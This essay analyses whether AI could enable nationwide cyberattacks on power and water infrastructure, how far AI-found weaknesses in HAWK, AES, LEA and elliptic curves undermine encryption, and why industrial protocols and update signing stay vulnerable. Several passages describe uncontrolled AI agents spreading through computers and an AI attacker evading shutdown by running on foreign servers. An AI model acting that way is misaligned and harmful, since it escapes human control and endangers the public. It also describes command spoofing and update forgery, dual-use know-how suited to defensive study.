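Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon assistant secretary for cyber policy, thinks AI will remove the main thing that has kept cyberattacks small. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) lists three reasons why governments have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects with cyberattacks: they couldn't predict the effects with confidence, they had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they didn't have enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to affect all three, but above all the shortage of experts.

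CNAS similarly argues that people plan and carry out operations slowly, and that a capable enough AI could remove this bottleneck. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, goes further. It describes AI programs that search continuously for vulnerabilities, adapt to defences and coordinate attacks on many targets at once, so that individuals could cause disruption that only governments could cause before.

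Recent evidence suggests that AI could supply the software skill such an attack would need. In an earlier RAND trial, AI tools gave people no statistically significant advantage at hacking tasks, and people using them almost never solved the harder ones. RAND's 2026 study found that the agents available by April had spread offensive skills much more widely, even to people without special expertise. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network for $168 a run. If every real site were like that network, 130 break-ins would cost about $22,000. Training 130 expert teams would take a government more than a month, but anyone with some money and access to such a model can run 130 copies of it.

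But the sites are not all like that network, and breaking in is only the first part of the job. Suppose preparing for one site takes 15 weeks of software work and study and five weeks of tests on real equipment. An AI that did the software work and study ten times faster would cut the total from 20 weeks to six and a half, making preparation about three times faster. For 100 different sites, testing would still take 500 weeks, or almost ten years in one laboratory. A large state could build ten laboratories, but a criminal gang or a terrorist cell would struggle to build even one in secret.

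These numbers are invented, and AI could improve on them. One test can cover several sites with the same equipment. Simulations could replace some of the remaining tests, though the attacker might not learn how accurate a simulation was until the attack. Opening breakers requires much less testing than destroying machines, which is another reason to expect shorter outages first.

The sources disagree less than they seem to. GovAI considers coordination the main difficulty, and CNAS and Hendrycks expect AI to be good at coordinating software agents. An AI could probably keep track of access at 130 sites, renew it when a password changes and send all the commands in the same minute. It is less clear that it could predict how a damaged grid would behave or how several thousand engineers would respond. Sulmeyer raises this problem of predicting effects but doesn't treat it as the main one. He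 may be right about a short blackout, but for one that has to last a week, prediction looks at least as important as the number of hackers.

John Halstead, also of GovAI, has a simpler reason for doubt. He said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that the damage from past cyberattacks has been relatively small. Possibly the costliest was NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, which spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. This is a fair point about the record, but Sulmeyer argues that a shortage of people shaped that record. If the shortage ends, past damage becomes a weaker guide to future damage.

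NotPetya also caused $10 billion in damage without anyone coordinating attacks on separate targets, because it spread by itself. The makers of such a program have little control over where it goes. It damages data on whatever computers it finds, which can be very expensive but is a haphazard way to cause a blackout. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series treats such programs as a separate risk, in a report by Halstead and Luca Righetti.

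### Who would want to do it?

The most capable attackers have had the strongest reasons to hold back. GovAI judges that the prospect of retaliation or escalation makes leading states significantly less willing to black out the US grid outside an active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, told Axios that the United States would respond, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. In Murray and colleagues' larger electricity model, the attackers are likewise cautious, wanting to inflict billions in losses but not enough to make retaliation certain.

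Even a state willing to attack might not want everything to fail. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects any very large attack to concentrate on a few targets or a single industry, because using all of an attacker's best resources at once would waste them. For example, an army that wants to delay ships leaving a port would gain little from a blackout a thousand miles away.

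War weakens the deterrent, because a country already under bombardment has less retaliation left to fear. A government that expects to lose might also accept risks it would refuse in peacetime. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Axios that an attack of unprecedented scale is sure to come, perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. He named Russia as a possible culprit because he considers it more desperate than China. His judgement about motives deserves some weight given his experience, but he gives no estimate that anyone could check.

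Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* and the earlier *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) both warn that AI could help attackers hide their identity, and so make attacks more tempting. This is a serious worry for a single break-in, but a campaign against a hundred sites would leave much more evidence. If the campaign came during a crisis over Taiwan, for example, few people in Washington would wait for the forensic report before deciding who was responsible. The danger may then be that they blame the wrong country. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

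Criminals mostly want money. The ransomware gangs that Murray and colleagues model seek around $100,000 from a small company and $1 million from a large one. A national blackout would draw the attention of Western intelligence services, and the victims might be unable to pay. A gang could still cause more damage than it intended by locking the computers of a supplier that hundreds of utilities depend on, but it would then have a strong incentive to help end the outage quickly.

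*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that small non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure, because they are harder to hold accountable and have less fear of retaliation. Some terrorists would attack in order to cause the suffering that deters a government. But terrorists are also the least able to carry out such an attack, so AI would have to supply nearly everything they need, including the skills, the engineering, the coordination and some substitute for a testing laboratory.

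The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, warns that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a superweapon, comparable in harm to nuclear weapons and perhaps easier to acquire. The comparison makes sense only if the AI could also attack many sites and keep their services down. An AI that could stop only a single water plant would be dangerous, but far less harmful than a nuclear weapon. By GovAI's reasoning, a terrorist group with an AI capable of a long, nationwide attack would probably have found more harmful uses for it.

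Ordinary deterrence might not work on an AI acting on its own, and a government may not know the AI's goal. RAND ran a crisis exercise on this problem. Players first advised the president on a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's computers with no known motive, and they had to advise the president again.

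An accident seems more likely than a deliberate campaign by an AI. Nakasone suggested that a state with hidden access to food or water systems could lose control of an agent and cause an outage by mistake. This is easy to imagine after the test incidents of summer 2026. But an agent that trips a breaker while pursuing another goal has no reason to interfere with repairs, so the blackout should end about as quickly as an ordinary one, unless the agent has also damaged something.

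An AI trying to keep the power off would need much more than the ability to hack. It would have to test its methods somewhere and avoid discovery for months. It would also need a way to keep running during the blackout, since data centres depend on the grid and their backup generators eventually run out of fuel. It could avoid that last problem by running on computers abroad, which US authorities would find harder to shut down.

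## Which encryption methods can still be relied on?

AES, the main hash functions and the new post-quantum standards still look sound in December 2026. RSA with long keys should stay secure for a few more years. The most common elliptic curves are in real doubt, because AI has found a weakness in some widely used method and most of the evidence points to these curves.

The reliability of encryption matters in a large attack because many systems share the same few methods. An attacker targeting 130 sites normally has to find a way into each one. If a common encryption method failed, it would fail on the same day at every site that relied on it, and few other common causes of failure could affect as many sites.

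### What cryptographers mean by "secure"

Two computers that already share a secret key can use symmetric encryption, and nearly everyone uses the AES cipher for it. Public-key cryptography gives each party a private key and a public one. It lets parties with no shared secret agree on one, and it lets the holder of a private key sign data. Most public-key systems so far have used RSA or elliptic curves.

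Cryptographers call a method secure when nobody knows an attack that takes a feasible amount of work. They count the work in powers of two, so a method with 128-bit security should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, gave this as the usual figure for AES with 128-bit keys, the popular elliptic curve P-256 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. They called it a conjecture that seemed reasonable because progress in attacking these methods had levelled off.

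Nearly all security proofs in cryptography are conditional. A cryptographer might prove that breaking a signature scheme would require solving a certain mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. It is believed to be hard because people have tried for a long time to solve it and failed. The one-time pad is an exception. It is provably unbreakable, but hardly anyone uses it because it needs a random key as long as all the data it will ever protect.

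AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose an attacker can try 10¹⁸ of them every second:

3.4 × 10³⁸ keys ÷ 10¹⁸ keys per second = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 11 trillion years

On average, the right key would be found halfway through the search, after about 400 times the age of the universe. In 2025, the world's Bitcoin-mining machines together made roughly a thousand times as many calculations per second, and a full search at that speed would still take 11 billion years.

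Greater intelligence doesn't shorten the search for a random 128-bit key, because no order of trying the keys is better than any other. An AI could design faster chips, but making the search a thousand times faster is only equivalent to shortening the key by about 10 bits.

An AI might, however, find a method that avoids trying every key. A private key for the elliptic curve P-256 is a 256-bit number, but a known method can find it in about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the 2²⁵⁶ guesses needed to try every key. Attacks on an older public-key system improved in several jumps over the decades, and each jump made some key sizes unsafe. Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed elliptic curves in the 1980s because the technique behind those jumps seemed unlikely to work on them. Published attempts to apply it to the curves in common use have failed, but nobody has proved that it can't work.

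Public-key methods give an attacker more mathematical structure to exploit than AES does. A public key has to be mathematically related to its private key, and the method is secure only if nobody finds a quick way to compute the private key from the public one. AES has no such relation. It scrambles the data repeatedly using the key, and its designers tried to leave as little usable structure as they could.

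### What a quantum computer would change

A quantum computer can do certain calculations in far fewer steps than an ordinary one. Nobody has built one large enough to threaten encryption, and experts cited in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) think such machines are years away from use outside research laboratories.

A quantum computer could attack AES with Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. For AES-128, that means 2⁶⁴ steps, which must run one after another, and each includes a complete AES calculation. A machine that performed a million steps a second would need about 585,000 years. Dividing the work among a million such machines would make the search only a thousand times faster, so it would still take almost 600 years. For AES-256, the quantum search takes 2¹²⁸ steps.

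Hash functions turn any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to work backwards from the fingerprint to the data. Quantum computers would also weaken them only modestly.

RSA would fare much worse. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. Shor's algorithm finds the primes from the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, take the powers of 2 and keep the remainders after dividing by 15: 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. The pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. When the number to be factored has hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer cannot find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time, but a large quantum computer could.

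A version of Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve encryption. The private key is the number of times to add a point on the curve to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. The algorithm recovers the number from the public key. Longer keys would delay the attack only a little, so both families of encryption need replacing.

The main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secrets, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both hide the secret in a large set of equations with small random errors added. School algebra could solve the equations without the errors, but the errors mean that an attacker in effect has to find one particular point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, called a lattice. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on any kind of computer for the lattices these standards use. To keep the keys short, both standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, and that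 structure might one day help an attacker.

Hash-based signatures rely on fewer assumptions. In the simplest version, the signer publishes the hashes, or fingerprints, of many secret values. The message determines which of those values the signer reveals, and anyone can check them against the fingerprints. A forger would have to reverse the hash function. Hash-based signatures are therefore probably the safest available, but they are large. The smallest under NIST's standard, SLH-DSA, is nearly 8,000 bytes long, compared with 64 for P-256. Two parties also can't use hash-based signatures to agree on a secret.

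NIST published its plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography in October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. By December, NIST was promising a faster timetable.

| Family | Used for | Effect of a large quantum computer | Official US view, December 2026 |
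|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Encrypting data with a shared key | Modest: AES-128 weakened on paper, AES-256 still out of reach | Stays in use; 256-bit keys for national security systems |
| Hash functions (SHA-2, SHA-3) | Fingerprints of data, parts of signatures | Modest | Stay in use |
| RSA | Agreeing on secrets, signatures | Breaks it | On the way out; the NSA accepts 3,072 bits as a stopgap |
| Elliptic curves | Agreeing on secrets, signatures | Breaks them | On the way out; the NSA's stopgap list has the larger curve P-384 but not P-256 |
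| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Agreeing on secrets (ML-KEM), signatures (ML-DSA) | No known practical attack | NIST remains confident in them |
| Hash-based signatures (SLH-DSA) | Signatures | Modest | NIST standard since 2024 |

### What AI found in the open

In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on HAWK and a shortened form of AES. Its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attacks at a cost of about $100,000 each, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

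HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum signature standard, had survived two years and two rounds of expert review. Earlier research had shown that a certain hidden symmetry in a lattice would make an attack easier, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could exploit. The AI model Mythos found one, and the work took about 60 hours. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly just managed the project. One copy of the model dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

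For HAWK's smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to under five minutes. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, nobody was using HAWK yet, and the attack doesn't carry over to ML-DSA or to lattices in general. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as safe as before, which removed much of its appeal. It has since dropped out of the competition.

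The AES result is more impressive mathematically but less dangerous in practice. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study shortened versions to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best earlier attacks on seven rounds had to try 256 values at one stage. Mythos found a calculation that gives the same result whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip that stage. This and some other improvements made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

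Nobody could carry out this attack, because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice with the same key. At a trillion messages a second, this would take 1.3 trillion years. The attack also works only on a version of the cipher with three rounds removed.

Claude at first dismissed the problem, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher had to push it several times to look for something new. The model took about a week to find the answer, and two people then took nearly a month to check it.

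A third cipher, LEA, gives more reason for concern. It is an international standard for small, low-power devices and uses 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps. Mythos reduced this to about a billion messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher still has 11 more rounds than the attack covers. But this improvement is many millions of times larger than the one on AES, and one likely reason is that far fewer people had studied LEA. If so, obscure ciphers are the main concern. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use today have had too little scrutiny and might have important undiscovered weaknesses.

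In November, Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys within weeks, as Digg reported. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. An attacker who can reuse part of the work across many keys needs less computation for each one, so keys that were not worth attacking one at a time may be worth attacking together.

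However, 1,024-bit keys were already obsolete. NIST stopped approving them for new signatures at the end of 2013. By the usual estimates, breaking one takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, while breaking a 2,048-bit key takes about 2¹¹², or roughly four billion times as many. An attack that makes 1,024-bit keys practical to break would therefore still be far too slow against 2,048-bit keys, unless it also works much better on large numbers than the older methods do.

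On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model about lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record, and a computer has checked the proofs. The other contains a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

Quasi-polynomial time lies between the polynomial growth that makes an attack practical and the exponential growth that makes it infeasible. For a problem of size n = 1,024, a method that needs n² steps would take about a million. One that needs n to the power log₂ n, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and an exponential method that needs 2ⁿ would take 2¹⁰²⁴. These figures illustrate how a method can be a major theoretical advance and still be too slow to break real keys, though they don't describe Anthropic's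 algorithm itself.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026) also assessed the research and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic was slightly more cautious, saying the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." These positions are compatible, since NIST was deciding what people should install now and Anthropic was considering the decades after that.

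### The discovery that nobody will describe

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

The NSA sounded more worried in its own notice the same day, where it referred to "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They conflict less than they appear to, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, and because the NSA was describing the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". Tsai (2026)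 quotes the full passage in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery the next day, telling journalists that it "is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it was separate from Anthropic's lattice research and posed no immediate threat. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and thought it would remain a matter for national security. But he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

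NIST didn't name any algorithms either. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's expression of confidence seemed to cover only the published lattice work, so readers couldn't tell whether the secret findings also threatened the new standards.

The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December. Researchers at each company found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

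Most of the public evidence points to a weakness in elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, particularly P-256. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use, but accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It did not say that anyone had broken the methods it listed for removal, none of which it currently approves for those systems. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, nevertheless inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers. Soghoian also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

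Google's actions are better evidence than rumours, because they will cause many people trouble. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites) that sign with P-256. Any site that depends on such a signature has about three months to get a new certificate, or its visitors will see a full-page warning. Google mentioned "increased urgency" but gave no technical reason.

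According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026), the New York Times reported on 7 December that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced it in November. A summary published the next day, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), adds that the weakness affects one version of the method and can be exploited without a quantum computer. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed which method is involved.

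It is less clear whether RSA is affected. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that RSA is not. The NSA's advice about 3,072-bit keys supports that report, and Prince may simply have wanted people to replace everything a quantum computer could break.

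### How broken is "broken"?

Cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack that takes clearly less work than the method was supposed to require, even if no one could yet carry it out. int08h's blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) concludes that P-256 probably offers significantly less than 128 bits of security, but notes that no public paper shows how much less, or whether other elliptic curves share the problem.

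The size of the loss makes an enormous difference. Here are some invented possibilities, for an attacker who can do 10¹⁸ steps a second:

| Work needed to recover one P-256 key | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ steps (the old estimate) | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ steps | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ steps | 18 seconds |

A cryptographer would call P-256 broken in each of the last three rows. In the 2¹⁰⁰ row, nobody could read any messages. In the 2⁸⁰ row, a rich government could attack a few important keys, although a machine a thousand times slower would take 38 years per key. In the 2⁶⁴ row, criminals would soon be carrying out attacks too. Whitehouse's remark that the threat is a matter for national security could fit an attack near 2⁸⁰ or a weaker one that officials expect to improve. On 3 December, experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm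 as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That remains true if they meant an attack that anyone could use.

An attack that takes a lot of resources to break each key would also be poorly suited to causing a nationwide blackout, unless one key covered many sites. An equipment maker, for example, may sign the software for thousands of controllers with a single private key. An attacker who recovered that key could sign a false update for all of them without having to break a separate key for each site.

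Both the NSA and its critics have warned that spies may be recording encrypted traffic now to read later. This is a serious problem for diplomatic or medical secrets, which may stay sensitive for decades, but it matters less for a water plant. Last year's command to start a pump is of little use to an attacker unless the recording also contains passwords or network plans that are still current. A forged signature, however, is dangerous for as long as equipment accepts it.

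Wang suspects that the NSA had an expensive attack on 256-bit curves by 2015 and that AI has rediscovered it, mainly because the NSA dropped P-256 that year from its list of algorithms approved for protecting secret information. That is suggestive, but the agency could have had an ordinary reason to prefer longer keys. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though he might not know everything his American colleagues know. Soghoian thinks only people with access to classified information could settle whether the NSA already had the attack.

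Even if nobody knew about the flaw before October, others may soon find it. Two companies found much the same thing within about a month of each other, though this is weaker evidence if OpenAI had already heard that there was something to find. Everyone has now heard that a flaw exists, including laboratories outside the United States, and researchers who know this are much more likely to keep looking for it.

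### Should surviving AI make a method more trustworthy?

Cryptographers have always come to trust systems that survive repeated attempts to break them, and Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own research on these grounds. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Before AI could help, people had already found fatal flaws in post-quantum candidates, including SIKE, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop. By this argument, it is good that HAWK failed before anyone depended on it, and AES deserves more trust than it did a year ago.

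The opposing argument is that expert review must be worth less than people thought, because two years of it did not find in HAWK what a model found in 60 hours, and that every other method's reputation depends on expert review. The suspected flaw in P-256 makes this argument much stronger, because cryptographers have studied elliptic curves for four decades.

Some simple arithmetic shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a method has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and that an AI search would find such a flaw 60 percent of the time. Let f be the chance of a flaw and d the chance that the search detects it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is:

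f(1 − d) ÷ [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)] = 0.02 ÷ 0.97, or about 2 percent

So the method has become more trustworthy. But suppose that flaws in other methods have meanwhile persuaded everyone that the starting figure should have been 15 percent. The same unsuccessful search then leaves a chance of 6.6 percent, which is higher than the 5 percent people believed in before any AI search. In that case, people should trust the method less than they used to, even though it is safer than an untested one.

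The optimists have the better case on AES. It was already the most studied cipher, and the attack Claude produced after using a billion tokens on the seven-round version is still impossible to carry out. The evidence on structured lattices is more mixed, because the same set of papers contained both an attack and arguments for their security. The pessimists are most convincing about methods that few people have examined.

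The optimists' argument also depends on outsiders seeing the results of the search, which they often can't. int08h quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, for fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Both companies are making it harder to use their models to develop new attacks on common encryption methods. These precautions are understandable, but they mean that when the public hears nothing about a method, it may have withstood attack, nobody may have tried to break it, or the result may be secret.

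An encryption method's resistance to the AI models of 2026 is weak evidence that it will resist those of 2028. Anthropic says that within a single year its models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. But if AES keeps surviving as the models improve, that will be much stronger evidence of its security than human attacks alone could have provided.

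Nobody can be sure which encryption method will fail next, so it makes sense not to depend on just one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the ability to switch methods is now a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm. But there are few alternatives so far. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both based on lattices, so one advance in attacking lattice problems might weaken both. Hash-based signatures could replace ML-DSA, but the official non-lattice backup for ML-KEM is still unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

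Until that backup is ready, engineers can combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both, just as a water plant can fit two makes of controller. For web traffic, Google recommends combining ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method called X25519. But X25519 also has 256-bit keys, so the undisclosed weakness might extend to it. If it does, an attacker who could exploit it would have only ML-KEM left to break.

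## Where does encryption fail to protect infrastructure?

Attackers have rarely needed to break encryption to damage infrastructure. Much of the equipment uses no encryption, and stealing a password is usually easier than breaking the encryption on the rest. In a power station or water plant, cryptography is most useful for proving that a command or software update is genuine. A weakness in a common method, such as the one people suspect in P-256, would therefore do the most harm by letting attackers forge updates, particularly for devices whose keys nobody can change.

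### Controllers that accept any command

Many industrial protocols, the formats in which controllers exchange messages, date from a time when only people inside the plant could reach the wiring. Modbus, which is still common, appeared in 1979. A Modbus command contains a device number, an action and usually a value, and over a serial cable it ends with a short error check. The check detects errors caused by electrical noise, but anyone can calculate it, and nothing in the message shows who sent it. An intruder on the network can therefore stop a pump by sending a correctly formatted command.

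In February 2026 CISA published a study of why insecure industrial protocols are still in use, although secure versions of the main ones have existed for more than twenty years. The agency interviewed operators and worked with equipment makers and standards bodies, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). CISA warned that attackers can "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", as quoted by the news site MeriTalk.

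The secure versions typically add a tag to each command. The control room calculates the tag from the command, a counter and a secret key that it shares with the controller. The controller repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the results differ. The counter prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded command. A digital signature can replace the tag. The control room signs the command with a private key and the controller checks it with the matching public key, so the controller doesn't have to hold a secret.

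Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing a command, even if nobody can break it. Suppose 0 means "pump off" and 1 means "pump on", and the control room uses a one-time pad. It adds a secret random bit to the command and sends 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. If the secret bit is 1, "off" is sent as 1. An attacker who doesn't know what the command is can still change that 1 to 0 on the way. The controller then adds the secret bit again, gets 1 and starts the pump.

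Most modern encryption software includes a check against such changes, but operators still need to confirm that their equipment enforces that check, as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes in its report on the CISA study.

### Stolen keys, bad random numbers and the wrong person at the screen

An intruder with a supplier's password gets the same encrypted connection as the supplier's engineer, and the encryption hides the intruder's commands from anyone monitoring the connection. Often the intruder doesn't have to steal a password. Many of the devices in the American water systems attacked in 2026 had default passwords or none at all, and should not have been on the internet (Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*).

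Manufacturers can also make keys too easy to steal. In 2022 researchers at the security company Claroty extracted a private key that Siemens had built into two families of controllers. Anyone who got the key out of one device could use it against the others. Newer versions give each device its own key, so a stolen key endangers only one machine.

The best-known case of stolen signing keys is Stuxnet, the program that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz. Windows checks whether a driver, a program that runs with deep access to the computer, carries a signature from a recognised company. Stuxnet's makers signed their drivers with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted the drivers as ordinary products. VeriSign, which had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it in July 2010, after the damage at Natanz. Within days, researchers found another driver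 with JMicron's signature. Nobody has explained publicly how the thieves got the keys, but some researchers suspected a burglary because the two companies had offices in the same science park.

A sound encryption method can also fail because of the software that implements it. RSA depends on each key having its own secret primes, but in 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues found many devices on the internet that had chosen their primes with too little randomness. Some pairs of devices shared a prime, which makes both keys easy to break. For example, if the keys are 77 and 91, their difference is 14. Dividing 77 by 14 leaves a remainder of 7, which divides 14 exactly, so both keys contain the prime 7, and the other primes must be 11 and 13. This calculation is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, although factoring either number alone would be infeasible. Heninger's team recovered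 the private keys of about 0.5 percent of the servers they found that used the encryption that protects websites. Most of these were routers, firewalls and similar small devices.

Finally, the attacker may control a computer at one end of the connection. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers operated the control screens, so the substations received commands from the right computers. Better encryption on the lines to the substations would not have prevented the blackout, because it would have protected the attackers' commands too.

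### Why operators have been slow

The oldest equipment is the hardest to protect. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) describes plants that still need Windows XP because essential software won't run on anything newer, and nuclear sites that may have to keep decades-old systems because those are the ones regulators have approved. Any change can require repeating extensive safety tests.

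Newer equipment can be expensive to protect too. Operators in the 2026 study said upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component itself, sometimes with licence fees on top. They found segmentation and network monitoring easier to budget for.

Some operators also worry that cryptography will add too much delay. The international standard IEC 61850 allows certain protection messages in substations at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, and a digital signature could take up much of that time on a slow processor. Authentication tags made with a shared key need far less calculation, so the time limit should rule out fewer devices than these operators fear.

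Operators also fear expired certificates. A certificate links a public key to its owner and is valid only until a fixed date. If nobody renews it in time, a controller may treat it as invalid and drop a critical safety message. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software, with no attacker involved, cut off mobile data for most of a day on the British network O2, which served more than 30 million people. In many plants it is also unclear who should renew certificates, because operators look after the devices and security staff look after the certificates.

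A reasonable compromise is for an expired certificate to set off an alarm without stopping a critical process such as a chlorine pump. A buyers' guide that several governments issued in January 2025, available from the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, recommends products whose certificates "fail loudly" in this way. But staff may get used to the alarm and never renew the certificates, which would leave an old stolen key useful indefinitely. Some operators told CISA they might ignore expiry dates at first and enforce them once they trusted the system, which seems better than having no signatures at all.

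Operators have resisted securing their communications partly because many wrongly assumed it meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to diagnose and intruders harder to spot. Messages can instead be signed, which leaves them readable. According to Help Net Security, CISA advises operators to sign communications broadly and to encrypt only what is sensitive, such as passwords. It wants them to start with remote access and uploads of firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

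Operators who can't replace old controllers can put a gateway in front of them to check their messages. This is cheaper than replacement, but an intruder who gets onto the network behind the gateway can still command the controllers freely.

### Why updates need signatures most

CISA considers attacks on secrecy less damaging in operational technology (OT) than in an office. False messages are the bigger danger, and a forged update is worse than a forged command. A forged command may stop a pump once, and the operator can start it again, but a forged update can change everything the controller does, including what it reports to the operator, and remains after a restart. Manufacturers try to prevent this with a chain of checks called secure boot. When the device starts, a small program built into the hardware checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, until the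 whole system is running. An attacker who can forge the manufacturer's signature can pass every check, and the malicious program is then very hard to find.

A signature proves only that an update came from the holder of the key, not that the update is safe. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers inserted malicious code into network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed the signed update. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 was genuine too. So manufacturers have to protect the computers that build their software as well as the signing key, and operators need to test what they install. Devices should also refuse old versions, since an attacker could otherwise install a genuine update from five years ago and use a flaw that the maker has since fixed.

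The suspected flaw in P-256 would matter little to a plant whose controllers never check signatures, because anyone who can reach those controllers can already command them. It would hurt better-protected plants, which rely on signatures to keep out false updates. CISA made a similar point in 2024 when it said that quantum computers would make attacks on OT easier, but that a skilled attacker could already cause comparable damage without one.

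### Old recordings and new forgeries

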